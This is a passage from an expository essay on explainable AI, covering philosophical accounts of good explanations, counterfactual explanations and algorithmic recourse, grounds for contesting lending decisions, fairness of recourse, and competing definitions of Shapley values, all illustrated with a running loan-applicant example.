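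Some philosophers want an explanation to give the mechanism as well as the cause. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a metal rod that expands when heated. One can explain this by citing the law that all metals expand when heated, or by describing the mechanism, in which the atoms vibrate more vigorously and so move further apart on average. A mechanistic explanation of the loan decision would describe how the network combined the applicant's balance with her other data at each stage, which no counterfactual explanation does.

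### Contrasts and listeners

An explanation may be irrelevant to the applicant if it answers a question she did not ask. Räz illustrates this with the question of why Adam ate the apple. With the stress on "Adam", the contrast is with other people, and a good answer is that nobody else was there. With the stress on "apple", the contrast is with other food, and a good answer is that there was also pie but Adam is watching his diet. The contrast determines which part of the causal history is relevant, an idea Räz traces to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen.

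An applicant's question "Why did the bank refuse me?" is similarly open, since a full answer might go back to the data used to train the model. "Why did it refuse me and not approve me?" is narrower, and the answer is what separates refusals from approvals. Räz narrows the question further, to which inputs close to the applicant's would have led to approval. A counterfactual explanation answers that question. The applicant could also ask why this year's model refused her when last year's would have approved her. Changing her balance in the data would not answer this, because the relevant difference lies in the models or their training.

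Tim Miller, a computer scientist whose review of the social sciences has shaped much of this research, claims that all explanations are contrastive, meaning that they explain why one thing happened rather than another. Räz disagrees, arguing that if a model is a weighted sum of a few variables, someone can fully explain why it produced an output without comparing that output to an alternative.

Miller's other main point is that people do not expect an explanation to give the whole causal chain. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) summarises social-science findings that people usually choose one or two causes out of many, and may choose them because they suit their way of thinking, not because they are more accurate. It also reports that listeners are dissatisfied with explanations that conflict with what they already believe. Shvo (2020) cites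 experiments by Slugoski and colleagues in which people explained the same thing differently depending on what they thought each listener believed.

These findings describe how people explain things, but they don't show that people explain things well. An explanation can save the applicant time by leaving out what she already knows, but she may end up with a false belief about why the bank refused her if it omits what she would rather not hear.

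### Understanding

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) judges explanations by whether they provide understanding. On his account, grasping an explanation of an event is enough to understand why it happened. The explanation must contain information about causal patterns, meaning regular relationships of the kind Woodward's test picks out. To grasp it, a person must accept it and be able to use the information; merely feeling that they understand is not enough.

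Suppose the bank's letter mentions the applicant's balance. She understands the refusal to some degree if she can work out from the letter that moving $10,000 from another bank would help and that a new job at the same salary would not, but not if she can only repeat what the letter says. Understanding comes in degrees, so hers can be genuine even if the engineer understands the refusal better.

Fleisher connects this with the normative explanations that Vredenburgh requires. If the bank says that a low income made default likely, the applicant must be able to understand this, and it must be the real reason for the decision.

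### Faithfulness against intelligibility

These two conditions are in tension. The most faithful explanation of a network's output is the complete record of its computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output. It also satisfies Hempel and Oppenheim's criteria, leaving aside the question about laws, and it contains the whole mechanism. But it is as complicated as the network, so an applicant who received it would be no better off.

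Any explanation shorter than a full description of the network has to leave something out, but it can still be true. "With $14,000 in your account you would have got the loan" can be exactly true even though it omits nearly everything about the network. The applicant may wrongly infer from it, for instance, that nothing else counted against her or that $14,000 will still be enough next year. Other explanations simplify by describing the network inaccurately. A list of weights implies that each input adds a separate amount to the score, but in the network the effect of her balance may depend on her age.

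The conflict between faithfulness and intelligibility would persist even if researchers could identify every feature a network responds to. Fleisher expects many of these features to be complex combinations that look arbitrary to people. A faithful explanation would then have to mention quantities that nobody has a word for, and making it intelligible would mean replacing them with something more familiar.

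### The rationalisation objection

A post-hoc explanation that replaces what the network did with something simpler may not be an explanation. Babic and a partly different group of co-authors had already made this objection in 2021, when they called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" and said they give people only "ersatz understanding".

Fleisher sets out the argument in steps. A post-hoc explanation is a model that computes a different function from the original model, and it is imperfectly faithful because the two sometimes disagree. An explanation with both defects probably gives no significant understanding, so post-hoc explanations give none.

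Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. Scientists often use idealised models, which deliberately misrepresent what they describe, and philosophers broadly agree that people can learn a great deal from them. Students who learn Newtonian mechanics come to understand why objects fall, although the theory is strictly false. In his view, LIME likewise builds an idealised model of another model. He cites Ribeiro and colleagues, who used LIME on a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME's weighted sum worked nothing like the classifier, but it showed that the classifier relied on snow in the background.

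This reply defeats the general objection, because one model can carry true information about another that works differently. But it doesn't show that any particular explanation is good enough. Physicists know roughly where Newtonian mechanics stops being accurate, but a loan applicant doesn't know where LIME's weights stop applying. Suppose that near her present balance each extra $1,000 lowers her risk score by 0.01, but that the network's score drops sharply at $14,000. She would calculate from the weights that saving another $10,000 would lower her score only from 0.794 to 0.694, and she might give up on a plan that would have worked. An engineer could discover the error by running the network at $14,000. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanation methods are faithful often enough.

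Fleisher's reply offers less support for the explanations that language models give of their own answers. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that these are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process behind the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) attributes this partly to the models' lack of access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. LIME fits its simple model to the behaviour of the network it describes, and anyone can count how often the two disagree. When a language model is simply asked for its reasons, no such fitting connects its explanation to the computation.

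### A definition that includes the listener's beliefs

Two recent proposals try to say more exactly what makes an explanation good. In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) draw on counterfactual explanations but argue that a definition must also account for the listener's prior belief in each fact the explanation could mention.

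The addition matters because an output usually depends on several facts. Suppose the applicant would have got the loan with $14,000 in her account, and would also have got it if her credit file did not show a missed payment. Counterfactual dependence alone gives no reason to cite one fact over the other. But she knows her own balance and does not know about the missed payment, so she would learn more from being told about the payment. A loan officer who has seen her credit file but not her bank statement would learn more from being told about the balance.

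*Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) formalizes a similar idea. The listener has a model of how the system behaves and a set of beliefs about the situation, and she observes something that doesn't follow from them. An explanation is whatever, once added to her beliefs, makes the observation follow. A counterfactual explanation must also contradict something she believed, because she had wrongly assumed that her situation resembled one with a different outcome. For example, the applicant may assume that her case is like that of a colleague with the same salary and savings who got the loan. Learning about the missed payment corrects that assumption.

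A loan applicant's prior beliefs can affect an explanation in more than one way. A fact she is already certain of tells her nothing new, but she may not know that it mattered to the decision, so the bank's threshold must count as one of the facts the explanation could mention. If the bank says she missed a payment and she is certain she never did, she will not be convinced, but this may be the most useful thing she could hear, because it lets her dispute the record. A definition that favoured the explanation she finds easiest to believe would get this case wrong.

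Mahon and colleagues argue that good explanations of language-model outputs are hard to produce, and both parts of their definition are harder to apply to these outputs. A loan model has two possible decisions, but a language model could have written a vast number of other texts, so someone must first specify which alternative the explanation is about. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and changing the prompt may make one answer more likely without guaranteeing it. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) accounts for this randomness in considering what a counterfactual output would be.

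Explaining a language model's answer is also difficult because the listener has few relevant beliefs to build on. A bank can guess what most applicants know about their finances, but most users have no particular beliefs about the facts behind a model's answer, such as its training text and billions of parameters. Asking the model what would have changed its answer does not easily solve this, since *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that such counterfactuals are unreliable.

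### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead ask how researchers should choose between rival explanations of a network's internal workings. Two teams had studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and published seemingly valid explanations that described incompatible mechanisms. Researchers had no agreed grounds for preferring either one.

Under one framework for mechanistic interpretability, every explanation must be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace an unbroken causal chain, and make predictions that tests could prove wrong. Among explanations that meet these conditions, the framework holds that researchers should prefer those with more explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

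The Bayesian virtues concern probability. An explanation is accurate if it makes the observed data probable, and precise if it makes narrow predictions that could easily have failed. Its prior probability, given background theory, counts too. Another Bayesian virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation connects separate observations. For an explanation *E* of observations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

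log [ P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *E*) / (P(*x*₁ | *E*) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *E*)) ].

Suppose the bank has refused two people, one with $5,000 and one with $8,000. One explanation is that it tosses a coin for each applicant. Each refusal then has probability 1/2 and the two together have probability 1/4, so the ratio is 1 and co-explanation is zero. Another explanation is that it applies a single minimum balance, equally likely to be $3,000 or $14,000. Each refusal again has probability 1/2, but the two together also have probability 1/2, because a minimum of $14,000 would exclude both people. The ratio is 2, which gives one bit of co-explanation.

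Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the criteria of consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. An explanation is fruitful if it successfully predicts data that were unavailable when it was devised. Simplicity can be measured by the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the choice between them as an open question.

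The physicist David Deutsch requires a good explanation to be hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes when Demeter misses her daughter makes a testable prediction, but the same prediction would follow if the myth had different gods. It is harder to replace the tilt of the Earth's axis with something else and still predict the seasons. Formally, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its log accuracy minus its complexity. If the bank's engineers add an exception for applicants from one town that takes 20 bits to state but improves the fit by only 3 bits, the edited explanation is worse. Hempel's nomological virtue is an appeal to general laws, in this case laws about neural networks.

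Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues of an explanation, and apply the framework to existing methods. Sorting inputs into clusters simplifies a network's behaviour but gives no causal chain. Sparse autoencoders can be too easy to vary, because some of the features they find barely affect the output and researchers can enlarge the set of features without clear justification. Circuits are causal, but researchers usually study them one at a time, with few general principles to connect them. Compact proofs do best. This method turns an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure, and better explanations give shorter proofs of higher figures. As of 2025, nobody knew how to extend it to much larger models.

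### Where the proposals disagree

Suppose the bank's engineers discover a group of units in the network that estimates how many months of repayments an applicant's savings would cover. This finding accounts for thousands of refusals and correctly predicts new ones. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standards, it is an excellent explanation. The letter telling the applicant that she needed $14,000 does not qualify for comparison, because it traces no causal chain through the network. They claim only that such a letter is not a mechanistic explanation, not that it is useless.

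With Mahon and colleagues' approach, the order is reversed for the applicant, and the letter is the better explanation. It gives her a fact that made the difference and that she did not know, while a description of the units starts from things she has no beliefs about. The engineers' discovery could still help her if someone translated it into "your savings would cover only two months of repayments".

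The proposals also differ on the missed payment. It concerns one person, so it does little to explain other refusals, and an explanation of the whole pattern has more of the virtues. But the missed payment may matter more to the applicant than the pattern does, especially if the record is wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure prior probability and description length against a background theory, but that theory is a body of accepted knowledge, not one listener's beliefs.

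The complete record of the computation is not a good explanation under either approach. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it valid but far too complex. Most of the record also fails the counterfactual test, since a small change to a single parameter would usually not change the decision.

The listener's beliefs clearly matter when an applicant seeks recourse or wants to contest a refusal, and a definition that ignored them would be a poor guide to writing refusal letters. For safety, the virtues are more useful. A tester wants to predict failures that nobody has seen, and fruitfulness measures how well an explanation helps with this. Surprising the tester does not make an explanation a better guide to those failures.

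### Good for a purpose

Arguably, an explanation can be good only for a particular purpose. Räz defends a pluralist view of this sort, in which different questions call for different notions of explanation. He proposes that people specify both what they want to explain and what they will use to explain it. An applicant asks about an output, but a good answer may draw on the model's structure and training. Räz therefore rejects the common view that a model's inner workings are irrelevant to decision subjects because those people do not ask about them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that researchers with different goals may weigh the explanatory virtues differently.

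Pluralism leaves a lot of discretion to whoever writes the explanation. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou point out that different post-hoc methods can give different explanations of the same decision. Suppose the applicant could have got the loan either by paying off a debt or by putting more into a retirement account. A bank that sells retirement accounts has a motive to mention only the second option. A letter explaining the decision that way would be true, simple and useful to her, and it would pass any check of its faithfulness.

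Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that explanations aimed at recourse invite this kind of abuse, which undermines their ethical status. They recommend that explanations of AI decisions aim at understanding instead. In the example, the bank would then have to mention the debt as well, because an applicant who knows only about the retirement account cannot work out her cheapest option.

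Aiming at understanding reduces the bank's discretion but does not remove it, because a network may allow hundreds of routes to approval and a letter that people can understand has to select a few. A pluralist can reply that the listener's purpose counts, not the explainer's. Räz accepts some dependence on context but warns that explanations depending entirely on the person would lose their connection with the facts. The bank could hardly claim to serve the applicant's purposes if it chose the contrast for her, so one safeguard is to let her choose it by entering changes to her own application and seeing what the model outputs. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) notes that chatbot users often have no reliable way to do this, however fluent the reasons they receive.

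## What formal results show about recourse and contesting a decision

Applicants who cannot test changes themselves depend on whichever counterfactual the bank's software finds. Formal results show that a counterfactual can be a good guide for someone who wants a better decision next time, but it usually proves little about whether the last decision was right.

### Finding the nearest approved application

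Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the search its standard form. Whereas training adjusts a model's parameters, the search for a counterfactual keeps them fixed and adjusts the input. For an applicant with data *x*, a model *f* and a target output *y*′, it looks for the input *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

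The first term is large when the output misses the target, and the second is the distance between the new input and the applicant's own. The software raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to the target.

The changes a person is told to make depend on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on that feature, and adding up the results. They tried several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. To get an average prediction, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6 under plain squared distance, or the same grades and an exam score of 34.9 under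 the suggested distance. Both answers are true of the network, but the student could not use the first because a grade average of 8.4 is impossible.

### From the nearest input to the cheapest action

A counterfactual describes an application that would have succeeded, but not the actions that would produce it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that when a person changes one thing about their life, other things usually change too. Suppose a lender approves applicants when 2 × income + savings is at least 10, with both measured in units of $10,000. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 1 scores 7. If only her income changes, it must rise to 4.5. But if each extra unit of income also adds 0.4 to her savings, an income of 4.25 is enough, because her savings rise to 1.5.

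Karimi and colleagues search for the least demanding actions that lead to approval, counting each action's effects on the applicant's other features. This requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. The software first calculates how far the applicant is from what the equations predict. Suppose savings are normally 0.4 times income. An applicant with an income of 3 would normally have savings of 1.2, so if she has 1.0, she is 0.2 below the norm. The software then sets her income to a new value and recalculates her savings, keeping them 0.2 below the norm. At an income of 4.25, her savings would be 1.7 − 0.2, or 1.5.

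Karimi and colleagues prove that, if the causal model is right, the lowest-effort action found with it never takes more effort than one read directly from the nearest counterfactual, which was the older method. They estimated the difference for 50 refused applicants from a German credit dataset. On average, the older method's advice took 39 per cent more effort when the lender's model was a logistic regression and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the older method's advice was to wait six years, while the new method's was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. These effort figures are calculated, and they depend on causal equations that Karimi and colleagues estimated themselves.

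A wrong causal model can produce advice that fails. If the applicant's savings rise by only 0.2 for each unit of income, she will score 9.75 at an income of 4.25, and the lender will refuse her again. The more cautious figure of 4.5, which ignores the effect of income on savings, would still have been enough. But ignoring causes is not always safer. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual recommends a higher altitude, where the colder air cancels the benefit.

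Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because such models are hard to build and harder to explain to laypeople. They also intended counterfactuals to help people check their data for mistakes.

### Checking the record

The applicant cannot tell from either 4.5 or 4.25 whether the refusal was right. Suppose she really earns 4.6 and a clerk entered 3. Her correct score is 10.2, so the lender should have approved her. If she learns that an income of 4.5 would have been enough, she will realise that something is wrong. But savings of 4 would also have been enough, and if she learns only that, she may start saving without noticing the error.

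The search could return either a rise of 1.5 in her income or a rise of 3 in her savings. The distance measure that Wachter and colleagues suggest favours the change in savings if applicants' savings typically vary more than twice as much as their incomes. Whether she discovers the clerk's mistake would then depend on how much other applicants' incomes and savings vary. She is guaranteed to find it only if she sees her recorded income.

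The causal correction also does not apply here, because fixing a typing error in her income does not add to her savings. An applicant who really earned 4.3 would wrongly conclude from the figure of 4.25 that she had already qualified, although her correct score would be 9.6. So recourse and contesting a decision can require different numbers for the same feature.

### What makes a decision wrong

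*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines a wrong lending decision by the lender's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so its decision is normatively correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. "Normatively" does not imply here that the lender's aims are morally good.

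Lenders cannot observe future repayment, so they rely on probabilities. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that a person with features *x* will repay, and let τ be the lender's chosen threshold. Approving the person is epistemically correct if *p*(*x*) is greater than τ, and refusing is epistemically correct otherwise. With a threshold of 0.8, refusing someone with a 70 per cent chance of repaying is epistemically correct even if she would have repaid. The lender does not know the true probability either, so it uses a model's estimate and the features on file, both of which may be wrong.

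Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, which the table lists from the strongest ground for overturning a decision to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether this applicant would repay | Neglected overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what her features warrant | Incorrect feature values; predictive multiplicity |
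| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about her or someone similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for her or someone similar | LIME weights that conflict with a sound intuition |

If the record is accurate, an epistemic error implies both of the "somewhere" faults, but neither fault implies an epistemic error. A normative error does not imply an epistemic one either, as the example of the borrower with a 70 per cent chance shows.

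### Why explanations only show an error nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant in the German credit data whom a decision tree refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. People expect nearly identical requests to get the same answer, and they don't expect asking for 38 more to improve their chances. The tree is clearly flawed, since it was right about 68 per cent of test cases in a dataset where approving everyone would be right about 70 per cent. But the refusal may have been correct, and perhaps the tree should have refused the larger request too.

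Similar results hold for three pairs of explanation and intuition. A counterfactual can conflict with the intuition that similar people should get the same decision. LIME's weights can conflict with the intuition that more of a good thing, such as income, should not hurt an applicant. An anchor can conflict with the intuition that certain facts are enough to justify the opposite decision. Even if the intuition is sound, the conflict proves only that the model is wrong about the applicant's case or a similar one.

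A small artificial example shows why. Each applicant has one feature between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repaying, and the lender approves applicants whose estimated probability is above 0.5. The model's estimate rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as the feature goes from 0.5 to 1. The lender therefore approves applicants between 0.25 and 0.75, when it should approve everyone above 0.5.

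An applicant at 0.2 learns that she would have got the loan at 0.26. She is right that applicants this similar should get the same decision, but the correct decision is to refuse them both. At 0.6, LIME correctly reports that a higher value lowers the model's estimate, when it should raise it. The estimate there is 0.8 instead of 0.6, yet the lender is right to approve that applicant and everyone within 0.1 of her. The LIME result also assumes that the weighted sum fits the model closely, since a poor fit alone could give a weight the wrong sign.

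The argument about anchors is less straightforward, because an anchor can conflict with a sound rule even when the decision it explains is correct. For example, the anchor that everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 gets a loan conflicts with the sound rule that nobody below 0.5 should get one. An applicant at 0.55 still deserves her approval, and the rule doesn't cover her. If a sound rule did cover an applicant and required the opposite decision, the lender's decision would be wrong, but she could show this from the rule alone, without the anchor.

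These results concern what it takes to overturn a decision. Huang and Grote set a lower standard, which is enough evidence to trigger a review. A refusal that becomes an approval when the applicant asks for 38 more surely meets that standard. An explanation can therefore justify a review even if it cannot show that the decision should be overturned, although Freiesleben and colleagues consider even a reversal like this a weak signal, because most models make errors somewhere.

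### Evidence for overturning a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues consider three kinds of evidence sufficient, the simplest being evidence that a feature value is incorrect. If the applicant proves that she earns 4.6, and the model approves her at 4.6, then the refusal was epistemically incorrect. The proof assumes that the model is right, but a lender can hardly deny this while using it on everyone else. Applicants often cannot see such errors because they know only the data they supplied themselves. A bank may, for instance, have collected the court records of someone with the same name.

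Predictive multiplicity is the existence of equally well-supported models that disagree about the same person. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only details such as the random seed, and all perform about equally well. Sixty refuse the applicant and forty approve her. If she should get the loan, sixty models are wrong, and if she should not, forty are. Either way, a model picked at random had at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her. In general,

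P(wrong decision) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}.

This holds if her data are accurate and the lender samples the models at random, without regard to her case. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that all these models are equally justified, so a lender with no reason to prefer its own cannot defend the refusal.

That is a good reason to reopen the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision. The bound is the smaller of the two shares, so it can never exceed one half and cannot by itself show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. If ninety of the models approved her, the bound would fall to 10 per cent, although the refusal would look more suspicious than before. To conclude that she should get the loan, we have to assume that most good models are right about people like her. Even if all the models agree and the bound is zero, they could all be wrong. Multiplicity weakens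 the lender's defence, but mathematics cannot settle whether the lender or the applicant should get the benefit of the doubt.

Neglected overruling evidence is information the model didn't use that would change the decision. For example, a student whom software flags for cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, that beliefs should rest on all the evidence available. They also offer a proof that an ideal predictor with more information makes no more mistakes on average than one with less.

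More evidence is guaranteed not to increase the expected number of mistakes only if the threshold is one half. Suppose a lender with a threshold of 0.8 approves a group of people who each have an 85 per cent chance of repaying. It is wrong about 15 per cent of them. New evidence then shows that half the group have a 95 per cent chance and the other half 75 per cent. The lender now refuses the weaker half and is wrong about 40 per cent of the group. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense if a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good borrower, and by that standard the lender still does better than before. More evidence therefore serves the lender's aims, but it can also lead the lender to refuse more good borrowers.

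In practice, a lender's model can rarely process evidence the lender didn't ask for. The applicant must persuade a person that the evidence matters, and the two sides negotiate. No one can catch every mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an applicant who seems certain to default but will later win the lottery and repay the loan.

None of these three kinds of evidence requires an explanation of how the model works, which strongly supports Huang and Grote's view that people can contest a decision without one. But an explanation can help them decide which evidence to look for. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the classification would have been different if he ate meat. A vegan diet can cause fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, and patients with that condition tend to have too much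 iron. If he knows enough medicine, he can see from the counterfactual that his thalassemia is relevant.

### Discrimination

Freiesleben and colleagues leave ethical objections aside. If past discrimination has made a group less likely to repay, refusing its members can be epistemically correct and still unjust. Some counterfactuals can be strong evidence for such objections. Wachter and colleagues examined counterfactuals for five law students, and those for both Black students included being white. One of them would have got an average prediction with an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28, but only if the student had also been white. The network's predictions for these students therefore depended on race.

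The counterfactuals for the three white students did not mention race, although they came from the same network. So a counterfactual that leaves out race is not evidence that race had no effect. Wachter and colleagues themselves expect large statistical studies to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

Applicants may never see the counterfactual they need to contest a decision. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, who would have got a job if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. A search for the smallest change might return only the year of experience. They argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, since what counts as the smallest change is open to dispute. If recourse software excludes race and sex from the search because people cannot change them, it will never return that counterfactual.

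The number of checks needed to rule out discrimination grows quickly with the number of features. A model might refuse a woman of colour, and still refuse her if she were a white woman or a man of colour, but approve her if she were a white man, so someone has to check combinations of features as well as single ones. With *n* features that each have two values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, including single features, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

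### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals a limited number of times. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend "what-if" access, in which an applicant enters alternative data and sees the model's output. Kenji could then check directly whether he would have got the job if he were white. This also makes explanation hacking harder, since the employer no longer chooses which counterfactuals he sees.

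With too many queries, outsiders might reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information about other people, so methods that protect privacy have to limit the number of queries. Even a strict limit may not protect a simple model. If the lender in the loan example returned scores, three well-chosen queries would reveal its whole formula. That might be acceptable for a points score the lender could have published anyway, but not for a model it has good reason to keep secret.

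How well the remedy works depends on what has gone wrong. An applicant may need only one query to find an error in her record. If she enters her correct data and the model approves her, the data on file must have been wrong. When discrimination depends on combinations of features, a handful of queries will leave most combinations untested. That work is better left to auditors, who could use unlimited access to run all 1,023 checks without exposing the model to the public.

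Applicants may also not know what to ask. Kyle Behm, for instance, might not have thought to ask about the personality test. Huang and Grote compare such applicants to a patient who knows everything about her own life but cannot tell which part of it explains her headaches. They recommend caseworkers who know the model and earlier disputes and could suggest which queries to use first. This would make contesting a decision much more expensive, and they leave open how much expense is tolerable.

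### Advice that expires

Recourse takes time, and the lender may replace its model in the meantime. If the lender raises the required score from 10 to 10.5, an applicant who has worked her way up to an income of 4.5 will be rejected again. Researchers have therefore developed robust recourse methods, which search for the nearest input that would be approved under a large share of plausible future models. To be approved even if the required score rises to 10.5, the applicant would have to aim for an income of 4.75 from the start. According to *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025), this protection can require applicants to make substantially larger changes.

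Recourse advice can itself cause the lender's model to change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) defines recourse as performatively valid if it still works after the lender retrains its model on data that include people who followed the advice, however large their share of the new data. Suppose many applicants use the trick Lipton described, improving their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits. A good ratio may then predict little about repayment, and the retrained model may refuse the people who relied on it. Advice that makes people better borrowers is less likely to stop working in this way.

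*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) argues that robustness also has a social downside. It shows that highly robust advice has to direct people to regions of the data where favourable outcomes clearly outnumber unfavourable ones. These regions tend to reflect how the majority behaves, so applicants from smaller groups have fewer options and may have to become more like the majority to get a loan. The paper supports this argument with 7,020 simulated runs on 39 datasets, in which some people receive advice and follow it before the lender updates its model.

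They trace the problem to the assumption that applicants alone must guard against changes to the model. A lender updating its model usually has many equally good candidates, and it could choose one that would approve applicants who followed its earlier advice. Predictive multiplicity would then help protect recourse, as well as being a ground for contesting a past decision. The lender may not be able to do this for everyone, since two applicants' advice may hold under different candidates. It could instead promise to judge returning applicants by the old model for a year or two, though it would bear the losses if that model had become inaccurate.

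### Unequal costs

A model can approve two groups at the same rate and still make recourse harder for one of them. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, treat the fairness of explanations separately from the fairness of outcomes, and include equal cost of recourse in the fairness of explanations. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, cite earlier work in which minor changes to the data led to recourse costs up to 20 times higher for marginalised groups.

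Ezzeddine and colleagues distinguish fairness between individuals, which requires that similar people get similar advice, from fairness between groups, which requires that no group find recourse much harder or have fewer options. Suppose two people with similar finances are refused a loan, and one is told she needs another $10,000 in salary while the other is told he must find a co-signer and improve his credit score. This difference in advice is unfair between individuals even if recourse is equally hard on average for their groups. Their method searches for counterfactuals that satisfy both requirements at once, and on three benchmark datasets it did so while keeping the recommended changes small and realistic.

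The usual way to compare groups is by how far their refused members are, on average, from approval. This can mislead because if a lender starts refusing members of one group who fall just short of certain approval, that group's average distance falls and recourse appears easier. Ganesh and colleagues cite Barrainkua and colleagues, who argue that the difficulty of recourse should therefore be studied together with errors in the decisions.

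Distance from approval is also a poor measure of effort. Take two applicants who both have an income of 3 and savings of 1. One can save 0.4 of each extra unit she earns, and the other sends all his extra income to relatives. The first qualifies at an income of 4.25 and the second at 4.5, although both start equally far from approval. Even if they needed the same raise, it might be much harder for one of them to get. A lender that wants to equalise the effort applicants need to gain approval would have to know a good deal about their lives that is not in its data.

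## Tests of explanation methods on models whose workings are known

A feature attribution is harder to check than a counterfactual explanation, because usually nobody knows how much each input contributed. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem. Researchers can avoid it by building or altering a model so that they know the right answer in advance, then checking whether the explanation method finds it.

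A test of an explanation method needs a model whose own workings are known. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) generated 10,000 credit scores from a simple formula, trained several models on them and applied SHAP to each model. In the formula, the share of available credit in use moves a score by 25 points on average, and past delinquencies move it by 24. The SHAP values for a random forest were 24 and 22.4, in the right order, but those for a convolutional network were 22.6 and 25.4. Li takes this as evidence that no single explanation can be relied on. But the formula produced the training data, not the network's outputs. The network may have learned to give delinquencies more weight than credit use, in which case SHAP described it correctly.

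### Two ways to divide the credit

SHAP's rule for dividing an output among *M* inputs is

φ*ᵢ* = (1/*M*!) Σ*ᵣ* [*v*(*Sᵣ* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*Sᵣ*)].

Each input's share is the average change in the expected output when that input is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing a person's data one input at a time. The sum runs over these *M*! orders *r*, *Sᵣ* is the set of inputs revealed before input *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known.

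Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies certain conditions of fair division. But *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that a model can still have many Shapley values, because people define *v* differently. The interventional definition fills in the unknown inputs with other people's values, ignoring any correlation with the known inputs. The observational definition averages only over people who share the known values.

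Suppose a model's output is simply input A, and input B always equals A. Both are 1 for half the population and 0 for the rest, so the average output is 0.5. For a person with A = B = 1, the expected outputs are:

| Known inputs | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Under the interventional definition, revealing A raises the expected output by 0.5 in either order and revealing B never changes it, so A gets 0.5 and B gets 0. Under the observational definition, whichever input is revealed first raises the expected output to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

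Now suppose an output of 1 means high risk, A means living in a certain neighbourhood, and B means belonging to a racial minority. The model rates every member of the minority as high risk and nobody else. Interventional SHAP gives race no credit, which correctly reflects that the model never uses it. Observational SHAP gives race half the credit, and this is also right in the sense that a person's race is enough to predict the output. But the observational values would also be 0.25 each if the model used only race, so they cannot show which of the two inputs it uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this dispute with redlining, the classic case of a neighbourhood serving as a proxy for race.

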